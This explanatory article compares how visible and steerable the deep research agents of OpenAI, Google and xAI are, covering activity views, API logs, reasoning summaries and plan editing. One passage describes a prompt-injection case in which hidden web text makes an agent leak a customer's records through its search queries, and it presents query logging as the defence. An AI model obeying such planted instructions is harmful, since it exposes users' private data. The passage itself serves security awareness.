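# Transparency and mid-task intervention in the deep research products of OpenAI, Google and xAI

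## Deep research products and the 2025 comparison of them

A deep research agent is a language model that plans, searches the web, reads pages and writes a report with citations, taking many steps without a new prompt for each. Google, OpenAI and xAI released such agents in their chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok between December 2024 and March 2025. The user types a question, starts a run and comes back later for the finished report. OpenAI announced the ChatGPT version in *Introducing deep research* (2025), promising that it would do "in tens of minutes what would take a human many hours".

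Because deep research takes so long, it matters how much of the work the user can see and whether the user can change it. These hardly matter in ordinary chat, where an answer usually takes seconds and a user who dislikes it can ask again. In a deep research run, a misreading in the first minute can shape everything after it, and the user may not find out until half an hour later. In two 2025 papers that compared the products on these points, none of the three products let a user redirect the work once it had begun.

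### How a run works

If a user asks whether free buses reduce car traffic, the agent first splits the question into smaller ones: which cities have abolished fares, what happened to passenger numbers there, and whether anyone counted cars before and after. It searches for each, opens the pages that look promising and extracts the relevant passages. Then it compares what it has with what it still needs. If it has plenty of passenger figures but traffic counts for only one city, it searches for more traffic counts. One page might report that many of the new passengers used to walk, which raises a new question, and the agent searches for that as well. It repeats these steps until the material covers the question or the run reaches a limit on time or steps. Then it writes the report and attaches its citations.

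The middle step, where the agent revises its next move based on what is missing, is the main difference from a chatbot that runs a query or two and answers from whatever comes back. OpenAI described it as "backtracking and reacting to real-time information" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT can now perform comprehensive research for its users*, 2025). This step also means that an early mistake can misdirect later searches. If the agent takes a city's forecast of lighter traffic for a measured result, it may then search for the causes of a change that nobody observed.

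Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* that the details of how the commercial products implement this loop are not public. They add that most open-source projects instruct several copies of a model to follow a fixed workflow, while some newer work trains a model to search and browse by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outcomes. The group, based in Shanghai, also built an agent and published its loop in some detail. One component writes a list of queries, and a search engine returns the top five results for each, with a title, a snippet and an address. A second component uses these to choose which pages to open, extracts useful passages and discards pages it rates as useless. The first component then edits the current draft of the report and checks it against quality criteria it wrote beforehand. The run ends when the system rates the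 draft's coverage and depth as sufficient.

Much of the final report therefore depends on small selections, such as which five results a search returned and which page the system dropped based only on its snippet. The citations record very few of these selections.

### The three product lines

Google released the first of these products, Gemini Deep Research, in December 2024 and has kept the name. Its developer version, the Gemini Deep Research Agent, can draw on a company's private data as well as the public web, according to Google Cloud's documentation, *Use the Gemini Deep Research Agent* (current in August 2026).

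OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with deep research in ChatGPT, initially for Pro subscribers. On 17 July 2025 it added a second way to use the feature, through ChatGPT's "agent mode", in which the model has a visual browser. The original version stayed available. Since then "OpenAI's deep research" has been slightly ambiguous, although the company was still using the name in February 2026.

xAI's DeepSearch arrived with the Grok 3 model in February 2025 and DeeperSearch in March, by the chronology of Techpoint Africa. DeeperSearch worked alongside the older mode and took longer. DeepSearch itself was quick: it answered a question about the latest AI news in about a minute, from 40 sources, in a test described in The Decoder's *Grok 3 adds deeper search and AI image editing capabilities*. A one-minute run leaves a user much less to watch, and much less time to step in, than one that takes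 tens of minutes.

Musk's SpaceX acquired xAI, the maker of Grok, in February 2026. In July the merged business announced its new name, SpaceXAI, in a post covered by Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October Musk said he would rename it SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026).

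It is unclear whether DeepSearch and DeeperSearch still exist under those names in late 2026, but xAI still offered deep research in June 2026. *Multi Agent*, a page of xAI's developer documentation from that month, describes "Realtime Multi-agent Research", in which either 4 or 16 agents work on one question and a leader agent combines their findings into an answer. xAI recommends using 16 agents for deep research. The page doesn't mention DeepSearch, which suggests that the multi-agent mode has replaced it, at least for developers. The documentation covers only the API (application programming interface), through which developers' software uses the product, so it doesn't show which modes are available in the Grok app. It also predates the Grok 4.7 model, which launched in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

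### Raw reasoning and reasoning summaries

While it works, the model generates text about what it has found, what is missing and which page to open next. This text is its raw reasoning, or chain of thought. In the bus example, it might run to thousands of words and include abandoned ideas and repeated checks. A reasoning summary, which Google calls a "thought summary", is a shortened version written for the user. A long passage about gaps in the evidence might be shortened to one line, such as "Looking for traffic counts in cities that abolished fares."

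A summary is far easier to follow, but the user has to trust that it includes what matters. If the model considered a better source and rejected it for a poor reason, the summary may omit this. A list of searches and opened pages records the agent's actions, so it can show that the agent opened a certain page but not why the agent relied on it.

A company can be more open about one of these than another. In June 2026, for instance, xAI sent developers the leader agent's tool calls (searches and similar actions) along with the final answer, but encrypted the other agents' intermediate reasoning. A single score for "transparency" therefore needs a note on what it covers.

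### The July 2025 table

Ye and colleagues built Deep Cognition, an agent that lets a user pause a run and redirect it. Their paper includes scores and a table comparing the agent with the deep research products of OpenAI, Google and xAI. For Grok, their experiments used the DeeperSearch mode.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Gemini | Grok 3 | Deep Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | ★★ | ★★ | ★ | ★★★ |
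| Real-time intervention | No | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-grained interaction | ★ | ★★ | ★ | ★★★ |
| Preference adaptation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cognitive oversight | ★★ | ★★ | ★ | ★★★ |
| Interactive type | Input-Wait-Output | Input-Wait-Output | Input-Wait-Output | Cognitive Interaction |
| Interaction-driven annotation | No | No | No | Yes |

Ye and colleagues call a system transparent if it reveals its whole thinking process, from the search strategy to the grounds for its synthesis. Real-time intervention means that the user can pause the research at any moment to add feedback or new requirements. Fine-grained interaction lets the user address one element of the output, such as a doubtful claim, without restarting the whole task. Preference adaptation means that the system learns a user's preferences from their behaviour. "Cognitive oversight" is the paper's own term for a way of working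 in which people guide the system's thinking at critical points. The last row seems to refer to what the paper elsewhere calls "usage as annotation", where users' ordinary actions double as feedback from which the system can adapt.

Ye and colleagues label all three commercial products "Input-Wait-Output". The user enters a query, waits through a "black box" period of typically 5 to 30 minutes, and gets a finished result. Their criticism is of the waiting period, and they acknowledge that users have some influence before and after it. Systems like Gemini's propose a research plan or ask clarifying questions beforehand, and users can edit the report or ask a follow-up question afterwards.

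The table's stars are weak evidence because Ye and colleagues never explain how they assigned them. They give no scale and don't say who did the judging. This is odd, since they wrote a detailed guide for the participants in their user study, with transparency running from "black box operation" up to complete visibility of thinking, actions and browsed content. Without a similar guide for the stars, readers can't tell why Gemini earned a second star for fine-grained interaction and ChatGPT did not.

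The choice of criteria also favours Deep Cognition. The first four rows are the principles on which Ye and colleagues designed it, so its full marks there follow almost by definition. They call the four principles together "cognitive oversight", and the row for it adds no information because its stars match those for transparency in every column.

The paper's user study only partly agrees with the star ratings. Thirteen graduate students rated the products' transparency on a five-point scale, giving Gemini 4.00, Grok 3.19 and OpenAI 3.00, whereas the stars put OpenAI level with Gemini and Grok below both. The gap between Grok and OpenAI is too small to be meaningful with 13 raters, but the full point between Gemini and OpenAI is harder to reconcile with a tie. The students' scores and the stars both put Gemini ahead on fine-grained interaction. But the students also gave Gemini 3.77 out of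 5 for real-time intervention, a feature it lacks according to the table, so the term almost certainly meant something different to them than it does in the table.

The "No" entries for real-time intervention are better supported. Anyone with an account could have checked them, and Ye and colleagues state in their text that users could not interrupt a run in progress. However, parts of the table may be older than the paper, because for the three products Ye and colleagues cite the companies' own announcement pages, which they consulted on 14 April 2025. The table does not include OpenAI's agent mode, released in mid-July.

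### The October 2025 table

Yang and Weng (2025), in *ResearStudio*, published a second comparison three months later. They too were presenting a system of their own, one in which the user can pause the agent and edit its plan or its files. These are the rows for that system and the three product lines:

| Product | Online search | Open-source framework | Intervention before research | Real-time content adjustment |
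|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI DeepResearch | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google DeepResearch | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grok DeepSearch | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ResearStudio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The full table also covers the agents Kimi-Researcher and Skywork and the Canvas editors of OpenAI and Google. Skywork gets partial credit for real-time adjustment, limited to slides and documents, and the Canvas editors get partial credit limited to text.

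Yang and Weng define a tick as explicit support and a cross as "no native support found in the provided materials", which is weaker than "No". They do not identify the materials. OpenAI's cross for intervention before research could therefore mean only that the materials did not mention the feature.

The heading of that column is also vague. Google's tick is easy to understand, because Gemini proposed a plan that the user could refine. Yang and Weng do not describe what comparable feature Grok offered. They also do not say whether answering a clarifying question counts as intervention, which could determine whether a product that asks one gets a tick.

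Ye and colleagues' table places Grok last or joint last on every starred row, while Yang and Weng's table places it ahead of OpenAI on the one criterion that separates the three products. These ratings may not contradict each other, because the July table has no row for changes made before a run and the two papers name different Grok modes. But if Gemini earned its extra star for fine-grained interaction because of its research plan, and Grok had something equivalent, Grok should have received that star too. Neither paper contains enough detail to determine whether the ratings conflict.

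According to both tables, none of the three products allowed mid-run intervention, which means changing the goal, scope or sources of a run while it is under way. Both teams had a motive for finding this, since their own systems fill that gap. For ChatGPT, the finding is supported by OpenAI's announcement on 10 February 2026 that users could "now" interrupt a run to refine it. For Gemini and Grok, it rests on the two papers. Both tables describe the products of 2025, and the OpenAI entries have been out of date on this point since that February.

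## What users and developers can see of a run

A deep research product can show up to six kinds of information about a run: the search queries, the pages the agent opened, summaries of its reasoning, its tool calls, a list of sources, and a record that remains afterwards. What a person sees depends on the product, the date, and whether they use the company's app or build their own software on its API.

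Each layer helps with a different check. In the free-bus example, the search queries show whether the agent looked for traffic counts or only for passenger numbers. The pages opened show which results it picked, but not whether it used anything from them. Reasoning summaries give the agent's stated reason for each step. Tool calls repeat the searches and page visits in a form that software can process, and they also cover other actions, such as running code to average figures or searching the user's own files. A list of sources may include everything the agent opened or only what the report cites, and a reader needs to know which. Users are often away while the agent works, so they can check only what is still there when they come back.

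### What the apps show

When ChatGPT deep research launched in February 2025, a sidebar opened at the start of each run with what OpenAI described as "a summary of the steps taken and sources used". Such a sidebar is an activity view, a panel that lists the agent's searches, pages and steps. OpenAI told users they could step away during the run and wait for a notification.

By late November 2026, users could follow a run live and review it later. According to OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the finished report opens in a full-screen view with a table of contents, a "sources used" section and an activity history. OpenAI doesn't specify how detailed the history is, so it could list every query and page or only headings for the main steps. OpenAI also doesn't define "sources used", which could mean the pages the report cites or all the pages the agent opened.

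Deleting a chat also deletes its research results, and an employer's retention rules apply as well. Users can download the report as a Markdown, Word or PDF file, but OpenAI does not list the activity history among the download's contents. Someone who is sent the PDF may therefore see the citations but not the process behind them. Organisations can also get deep research activity from the conversation records that OpenAI provides for compliance purposes.

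*How Deep Research Works* (Sridhar and Selvan, 2025), a conference talk, describes how the speakers and their colleagues at Google DeepMind built Gemini Deep Research. Aarush Selvan, its product manager, said that once the user pressed start, Gemini listed in real time the websites it was browsing. A slide from the talk shows the panel partway through a run, with the line "Researching 56 websites...". Users could open and read any of these sites while they waited. Selvan noted that the team had built this list before "thinking models", which write out their reasoning before they answer, and he called this written reasoning another good way to show what the model was doing.

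Google's product page, *Gemini Deep Research*, as it stood in June 2026, describes a "thinking panel" that shows what the model has learnt so far and what it intends to do next. The panel gives information that a list of visited websites doesn't. A user who sees the agent open five pages about one city can't tell from the addresses whether it has found something important there or is stuck. A note that it still lacks traffic counts for that city would make this clear, if the note is accurate. The page does not specify whether the panel's contents stay available after the report is finished.

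After a run, according to Selvan, Gemini listed all the sources it had read and, separately, those it had used in the report. Pages it read but didn't use stayed in the model's context, the text it can draw on for its next answer, so they could still shape the reply to a follow-up question. The longer list is also the only place to find evidence that the agent read but left out, such as a city audit that found no change in traffic when the report on free buses concludes that traffic fell. Citations carried over when the user exported the report to Google Docs.

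There is less evidence about Grok. At its launch in February 2025, DeepSearch displayed how it understood a query and how it planned to respond, according to MediaPost's *Elon Musk's xAI Releases Grok 3, 'DeepSearch'*. It also displayed sources, since The Decoder's tester could report that an answer drew on 40 of them. The clearest evidence for the current version is xAI's developer documentation, which establishes what an app built on the service could show but not what Grok's own app shows.

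### The website counter

Gemini's live list included a running count of websites, which some users treated as a score. Sridhar and Selvan had not planned for this. Selvan told the audience that people were "trying to game that number to see how high it could go", and that some pushed it into the thousands. On its product page, Google mentions up to hundreds of websites.

The anecdote is a reason not to treat the counter as a measure of work. It counts pages, which vary enormously in how much information they add. An agent that opens the same press release on thirty news sites raises the count by thirty but gains no more information than it would from one copy. If users can drive the number up at will, it also partly reflects how they phrased the request. Selvan gave no figures on whether the reports from those enormous runs were any better.

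There is some evidence that more browsing helps. In its launch post, OpenAI published a chart of the model's pass rate on expert-level tasks against the maximum number of tool calls, and wrote that the model does better the more it browses and thinks about what it is browsing. But the chart varies the limit for one model across a set of tasks, and the model decides how to use its calls, so it is no reason to trust a particular report based on 300 pages over another based on 40. A rising counter is most useful as a sign that the run hasn't stalled.

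### Google's API

Developers who use an API receive whatever data the company's server sends, without a ready-made screen, and decide what to show their own users. According to *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's documentation for the API version, the developer's program sends the question with the background setting switched on. Google requires this setting because a run usually outlasts the time limit for an ordinary request. The server immediately returns an identifier for the run, and the program can then follow the run in two ways.

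Google gives developers two ways to follow a run, polling and streaming. With polling, the program checks at intervals whether the run has finished. Google's sample code checks every ten seconds. Each reply gives a status (in progress, completed or failed), and the sample code prints the report once the status changes to completed. With streaming, the connection stays open and the server sends events as they happen. Google lists the contents of these events as pieces of the report's text, generated images, and "thoughts", which are reasoning summaries.

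The stream includes the agent's thoughts only if the developer changes `thinking_summaries` from its default, "none", to "auto". Google warns that the stream otherwise "may only provide the final results". A developer could build a research app with streaming turned on and still leave users looking at a blank panel for twenty minutes, even though the agent can report its progress.

In the thread *Deep Research API (deep-research-pro-preview-12-2025)* on Google's developer forum, a developer complained that runs with complex prompts stayed "in progress" indefinitely. Someone replied that there was no known fault, that a test run had finished in about four minutes, and that a run that seemed stuck might still be working. The reply added that progress updates require the summaries setting. Most runs should finish within 20 minutes, and Google stops any run at 60, so a developer without summaries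 could wait up to an hour to find out whether a silent run was slow or broken.

None of the three event types is for search queries or opened pages. According to the documentation, the developer's stream includes these only when a summary mentions them, whereas users of the Gemini app could watch the list of websites grow.

If the connection drops, for instance after a 600-second timeout, the program can resume the stream by sending the identifier of the last event it received. Google also requires developers to let it store any background run.

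On 21 April 2026 Google replaced the December 2025 preview of its Deep Research agent with two versions, both running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, presented plain Deep Research as the faster and cheaper version, suited to apps where a person is waiting. Deep Research Max uses more computation to search and refine repeatedly. Their example is an automatic nightly job that has reports ready for a team of analysts by morning. The improvements they listed in "control and transparency" include live thought summaries and a step for reviewing the research plan before a run.

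Google estimates that a typical Deep Research run might make about 80 search queries and take in about 250,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), at a cost of $1 to $3. Deep Research Max might make up to 160 queries and take in 900,000 tokens, for $3 to $7. Nobody could follow that much material in full, so some condensing is inevitable. Google designed Max to run while nobody is watching, so its stored record matters more than its live display.

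### OpenAI's API

OpenAI's API has changed more than Google's. It used to offer two models built for research, o3-deep-research and o4-mini-deep-research. OpenAI shut both down on 23 July 2026 and named a general model, gpt-5.6-sol, as the substitute, according to its *Deprecations*. The August version of OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, still described the retired models. Developers who want deep research from the API now have to combine a general model with the web search tool.

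The record of actions is similar under both arrangements. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Deep research* listed the items that a response could contain: web searches, searches of stored files, runs of code, calls to outside data services, and the final message with its citations. Each web search item had an action, which could be searching the web, opening a page, or searching for words within a page. The current web search guide, whose examples use GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same three actions, but OpenAI cautions there that a search item will "usually (but not always)" include the queries.

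The missing queries matter for security as well as for research quality. OpenAI describes a hypothetical attack on an agent that can both search the web and read a company's customer records. Hidden text on a web page instructs the model to add a customer's details to its next search. If the model follows the instruction, the query sends those details to the attacker. A developer can find the leak afterwards if the log includes the wording of every query, but not if it records only that a search took place. OpenAI advises developers to log research requests, review them periodically and consider displaying the agent's steps to users.

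By default, an OpenAI response leaves out the full list of sources behind each search and the output of any code the model ran. Developers can request both through optional fields that OpenAI documents. The source list is broader than the citations. *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, a set of independent tests using the older GPT-4o model, treats it as containing every URL the model consulted. Developers can therefore list the sources consulted and the sources cited separately, as Selvan described for Gemini.

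The same set of optional fields includes encrypted reasoning. The raw reasoning behind an answer normally stays on the company's server, but *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains that the APIs of two providers send the developer's software a complete, encrypted copy. The developer can't read the copy, but the software stores it and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI offers this for developers who do not want its servers to keep the conversation between requests.

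Developers can read the reasoning summary, but its delivery has been unreliable. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers complained that they had requested summaries from the o3 models and received none. A reply on OpenAI's behalf called this known and expected behaviour under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools. Leaving the tools out made summaries more dependable, but that doesn't help with research, since an agent can't search without tools. The reply added that OpenAI had improved summaries for its GPT-5 models and that organisations had to verify themselves with the company to receive summaries.

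In 2026, the developer JD42 reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that requests for the short form of summary had begun to come back empty. A reply pointed to an inconsistency in OpenAI's documentation. The API reference listed "auto", "concise" and "detailed" as options, but according to the reasoning guide, different models support different ones. An empty summary field is therefore poor evidence that the model did little reasoning, since the developer may have chosen a setting that the model doesn't support.

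OpenAI keeps run data for a short time compared with a saved chat. According to its June 2026 guide, OpenAI kept data from background runs for roughly 10 minutes to allow polling, and kept stored responses in its logs for 30 days. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI keeps nothing, were supposed to leave background mode off, although OpenAI recommended it as the reliable way to run long tasks. If these customers wanted a record of a run, they had to keep it themselves. Developers could also skip polling by using the automatic completion notices introduced in OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, but these notices don't show what the agent did during the task.

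### xAI's API

xAI offers developers two quite different views, depending on whether one model does the research or several do. With a single model such as Grok 4.7, a program can watch each tool call as it happens, including its arguments, such as the search terms. xAI's *Tool Usage Details*, updated in October 2026, distinguishes between two counts that the response contains. One covers every call the model attempted, and the other only the calls that succeeded. They diverge when the model tries to open a page that doesn't exist, for example, or a deleted post on X. The distinction applies to any counter on a screen, and Selvan did not explain which of the two Gemini's website count resembled.

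xAI leaves out the results of the calls by default because they can be large, but developers can request them, according to xAI's *Streaming & Synchronous Requests*. Addresses are easier to get. xAI's *Citations*, updated in August 2026, describes a list of all the sources that the agent encountered, which arrives with every response. xAI states explicitly that the agent may have looked at a listed page and judged it irrelevant. The citations in the text of the answer are separate, and switching them on does not guarantee that the model will add any.

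Grok 4.7 also supplies its reasoning in two forms. According to xAI's *Reasoning*, in late November 2026 it returned encrypted reasoning with every response in the newer of xAI's two request formats, whether or not the developer had asked for it, and it also offered readable summaries. xAI's sample summary concerns a projectile launched from a 45-metre cliff at 30 metres per second. It gives the energy equation, calculates a final speed of about 42.4 metres per second and shows that the launch angle makes no difference. A reader can check each line, but summaries of research are harder to check this way because arithmetic can't confirm a remark that one website looks more reliable than another.

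xAI's multi-agent research reveals much less of a run. As of 24 November 2026, xAI still showed developers only the leader agent's tool calls and final answer. It encrypted the other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and included the encrypted data in the response only if the developer requested it. xAI says this is to keep the default response "clean and focused".

xAI bills developers for the tokens and tool calls of every agent, including those whose work is hidden, and the response reports usage totals. A developer might see that a run made 90 successful searches but be able to read the search terms for only a few. If one of the other agents misread a page and passed the error to the leader, the developer would see the leader's later work but not the original mistake. xAI describes reasoning summaries for Grok 4.7 but does not mention them for the multi-agent model, so a developer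 who wants to see how the research was done is better off with the single model, even though it may do less.

The table compares what each company documented for developers in the autumn of 2026. For Google's agent, "no separate event" means that the item could still appear in a reasoning summary.

| Layer | Google Deep Research agent | OpenAI model with web search | Grok 4.7 with search | xAI multi-agent |
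|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | No separate event | Usually | Yes | Leader agent only |
| Pages opened | No separate event | Yes | Yes | Leader agent only |
| Reasoning summaries | If requested | If requested and supported | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Encrypted reasoning | Not mentioned | If requested | Yes | If requested |
| Sources beyond those cited | Not mentioned | If requested | Yes | Not mentioned |

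### Reading one run record

The launch post for ChatGPT deep research contains several sample records, which show how much a reader can learn from one. In one of them the agent had to answer a question from GAIA, a public test for AI systems. The question concerned the 2012 conference proceedings in the journal *Scientific Reports*: which "nano-compound" did the one article that did not mention plasmons or plasmonics study? (Plasmons are waves of electrons in a metal.) The record from OpenAI consists of short headed summaries with markers between them for searches and page visits. It begins with these items:

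1. "Clarifying the search" restates the task and mentions silver and graphene as possible topics.
2. "Piecing together details" mentions a search for "Scientific Reports 2012 nanoparticle".
3. A marker reads "search action", with no query and no results.
4. "Navigating search filters" refers to the filters on the publisher's website and to articles about carbon nanoparticles in food caramels.
5. "Identifying conference proceedings" reports a result titled "2D quasiperiodic plasmonic crystals".
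6. A marker reads "browse action", with no address.
7. "Reflecting on potential issues" mentions trouble with a web page, perhaps because the site had blocked the agent.
8. A second marker reads "browse action".
9. "Considering dynamic options" raises the idea of a saved copy of the page, or a search for specific phrases.
10. Another marker reads "search action".
11. "Pinpointing key features" reports four conference papers from 2012, some of which mention "plasmonic" and should be excluded.

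A reader can reconstruct the order of events and the broad strategy from this. The agent searched, found a candidate, apparently failed to open a page, looked for a workaround and arrived at a shortlist of four. The reader also learns the rule the agent applied to the shortlist, which follows correctly from the question. The trouble at item 7 is especially useful to know about because a finished report may not mention pages the agent failed to read.

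The record also doesn't identify the page that failed to load, or show whether the second visit was another attempt at the same page. It names two papers with "plasmonic" in their titles, one of them in a later entry, but it never lists all four papers on the shortlist or gives the title of any that the agent could keep. The caramel study looks like a plausible answer, because it concerns a nano-compound and has no obvious connection with plasmons, but it isn't mentioned after item 4. The agent may have seen that the study wasn't part of the conference proceedings, or it may simply have moved on. To check, a reader would have to repeat the search without knowing exactly what the agent had typed. The reader also can't find out whether the omission mattered, because OpenAI withheld the end of the record and the final answer to avoid spoiling the test.

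Nearly all the information in the record is in the sentences below the headings. Six of the headings in the published part begin with "Piecing together", followed by nouns such as "clues", "insights" and "the puzzle". Users at the time would have seen somewhat more than this record, which was printed in an announcement, because the sidebar in ChatGPT also listed sources.

Even a summary with little detail can reveal a weak step. In a second sample from the same post, a chemist asked about gases in glassy polymers and told the agent to use only open-source information. The summary before one page visit includes the remark that a result from the publisher MDPI is "probably open access". This shows that the agent had noticed the restriction and, at that point, was guessing that the source met it. Neither the citation nor a list of the pages opened would have shown that.

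The API records have almost the opposite strengths. In OpenAI's June 2026 guide, the sample search item contains an identifier, a status of "completed", and an action with the exact query "positive news story today". The sample final message attaches a web address and page title to characters 123 to 145 of the answer. With records like these, a developer can repeat a search word for word and find the exact phrase that a citation is supposed to support. But the samples contain no reasons, and no field connects the citation to the search or page visit it came from. Repeating the query a month later may also produce different results, so a developer can recover the original choice of pages only by having requested and kept the list of sources from the run.

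## Editing the research plan before the run

A research plan is the list of questions or steps that an agent proposes before it starts searching. Correcting it is easy because the agent hasn't yet done any work that depends on it. A user who wants a report on free buses to cover only European cities can add one line to the plan. Twenty minutes into the run, the same correction could mean discarding half the pages the agent has read and rewriting most of the report.

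The share of failures caused by early mistakes varies by task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorted failed runs by the earliest stage at which an error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a test of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, about 78% of failed runs went wrong while the agent was choosing a direction for its search. On GAIA, about 6% did, and more of the failures came later, when the agent assembled its answer. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that the first errors in failed runs cluster at the beginning and the end.

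Users can prevent only some of the early failures. They can correct a plan that misreads the request because they know what they meant, but someone looking for an obscure fact usually doesn't know which search direction is right either.

An agent can consult the user before a run by asking clarifying questions or showing a plan the user can edit. Questions cover only the gaps the agent has identified. In the bus example, the agent might ask which countries to include but assume that "traffic" means cars entering the city centre. A plan can expose that assumption, but the user still has to notice it.

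### Clarifying questions

From its launch in February 2025, ChatGPT deep research asked users questions before starting a run. In Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, the reporter asked how publishers could benefit from the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media services. ChatGPT responded with four questions, including whether the reporter meant a legacy publisher or a digital-only outlet and how technical the analysis should be. According to Every's *We Tried OpenAI's New Deep Research*, users could ignore the questions but could not stop a run once it started, so Every advised readers to put effort into their answers.

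Developers who used OpenAI's API had to build this step themselves. OpenAI's documentation gave them a prompt template for a separate model to ask clarifying questions before the research model started. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, tested this arrangement on 50 research tasks. They used a language model to strip details from each request, and a simulated user revealed those details only in reply to relevant questions. OpenAI's research model then wrote a report. The average report score was 36.62 without questions, 40.26 with questions from OpenAI's template, and 44.86 with questions from a model the team had trained for the purpose.

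The test favoured asking questions because the team had removed details from the requests. When they used the original, detailed requests, their trained questioner raised the score only from 45.21 to 46.76. The simulated user's hidden preferences also came partly from the criteria for grading the reports, so good questions revealed some of those criteria. The results are reasonable evidence that questions help with vague requests, but the size of the benefit for real users is uncertain.

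Questions can also make a report worse. Luo and colleagues tested the built-in questions of Alibaba's Qwen Deep Research on tasks with user profiles. The questions lowered the score for how well the report suited the user from 5.73 to 4.59. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had seven models question a simulated user and compared each report with a target report for the task. The match improved in 74.4% of cases and got worse in 19.9%. These figures cover questions asked during planning, research and writing, so they don't show how much the planning questions contributed.

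It is also hard to determine the best number of questions by testing with simulated users. In the IntentRL tests, scores rose as the number of rounds of questions increased to nine, then fell at twelve. Simulated users don't lose patience, but many people would probably give up well before the ninth round.

### Plan cards in Gemini and ChatGPT

According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, as of January 2026, Gemini creates a plan and shows it to the user after they submit a question. The user can click "Edit plan" to change it, and the research begins when they click "Start research".

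Sridhar and Selvan demonstrated an early version in their 2025 talk. In their example, a venture capitalist asks about breakthroughs in small nuclear reactors and interesting companies in the supply chain. Gemini responds with a card titled "Small Nuclear Reactor Advancements", which lists researching, analyzing the results and writing the report as separate stages.

Selvan gave two reasons for the card. The first was to show users that this feature worked differently from ordinary chat, where many people asked Gemini for the weather or a joke and waiting five minutes wouldn't improve the answer. The second was that a good analyst explains their approach before starting work, so the client has a chance to redirect it. The card can set expectations even if nobody edits the plan, so a low edit rate wouldn't by itself mean that the feature had failed.

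OpenAI added an editable plan to ChatGPT in its February 2026 update. In TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses*, the reviewer asked for a comparison of social media use across age groups. ChatGPT first presented a summary of its planned research, which the reviewer edited to focus on people aged 35 to 50. The Start button had a 60-second countdown, after which the run would begin automatically if the user did nothing.

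According to OpenAI's help page in late November 2026, ChatGPT might still ask clarifying questions before the research began, as well as proposing a plan. Users could also choose sources at this stage.

It is unclear whether Grok offers a comparable step. At launch, DeepSearch displayed how it planned to respond, but this doesn't establish that it waited for the user to change the plan. Yang and Weng marked Grok as allowing intervention before research but didn't name the feature. Feng and colleagues tested the Grok 4.1 Fast model in research software that supplied its own question step, so their results don't show what users of the Grok app can do.

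### Google's three-turn example

Google calls the API version of this step "collaborative planning". The example in Google's API documentation concerns TPUs (tensor processing units), the chips that Google designs for AI. It takes three turns, each a separate request from the developer's program:

| Turn | Message to the agent | `collaborative_planning` | Continues from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
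| 1 | Do some research on Google's TPUs | True | – | A research plan |
| 2 | Focus more on how TPUs differ from competitors' hardware and less on history | True | Turn 1 | A revised plan |
| 3 | "Plan looks good!" | False | Turn 2 | The report |

While `collaborative_planning` is true, the agent returns a plan without starting the research. The program can show this plan to the user and send back their comments, such as a request for less history. Google gives every turn an identifier, and the program includes the previous turn's identifier in the next request's `previous_interaction_id` field, which links the comments to the right plan. The third turn includes the second turn's identifier, so the agent works from the revised plan. The program can repeat the second turn each time the user wants more changes.

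Changing the setting in the third turn approves the plan, regardless of the message. *How to use Deep Research with the Gemini API* (2026) warns developers that sending "go ahead" while the setting is still true will not produce a report. It tells them to set the value to false explicitly, but according to Google's documentation they can also omit the setting.

This design also means a program can approve a plan nobody has read. In Google's sample code, the program sends the fixed line "Plan looks good!" without waiting for a person. A log of the three turns would therefore show that the program approved the plan, but not whether anyone had read it. Planning is also optional. If the first request leaves out the setting, the agent starts researching immediately, so users of an app built on this API see a plan only if the developer has turned the feature on.

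In this example, the user describes what should change in the plan, and the agent rewrites it. The user then has to check whether the new version does what they asked. This check takes seconds for a short plan, but it is easy to skip.

### What a plan leaves out

The agent writes its plan before it has read anything on the subject. In TechFinitive's test, the reviewer's edit seemed precise, but the available sources divided people into different age groups. According to its activity log, the agent used ages 35 to 54 for data from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and two bands covering ages 30 to 64 for data from Pew, an American research centre. These choices affect the findings, and the agent could make them only after finding the data. The reviewer was reassured to see them in both the log and the report.

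Gemini's agent also keeps planning during the run, as it finds out what information is still missing. The plan on the card is therefore the first of several, and the only one the user is asked to approve.

Even an accurate list of questions may not indicate what the report will recommend. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task for pairs of users who differed in one relevant respect. The agent investigated the same broad subquestion for both users in 363 of 390 comparisons in an exploratory part of the study.

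The main study, with models from five families, measured how far the agent's behaviour differed between the two users in the expected direction, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). Search requests scored 0.15 and final recommendations 0.83. The gap is large, though the exact numbers are uncertain because language models did the classifying and could reach a stable reading for only 63% of the pairs of final reports. Although the study looked at search requests rather than plans shown to users, it suggests that two people could approve nearly identical plans and receive quite different advice.

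### Whether agents keep to the plan

No published study appears to examine how closely ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok follows a research plan that a user has approved. The nearest evidence comes from agents that write software or carry out tasks on websites, whose individual steps are easier to check.

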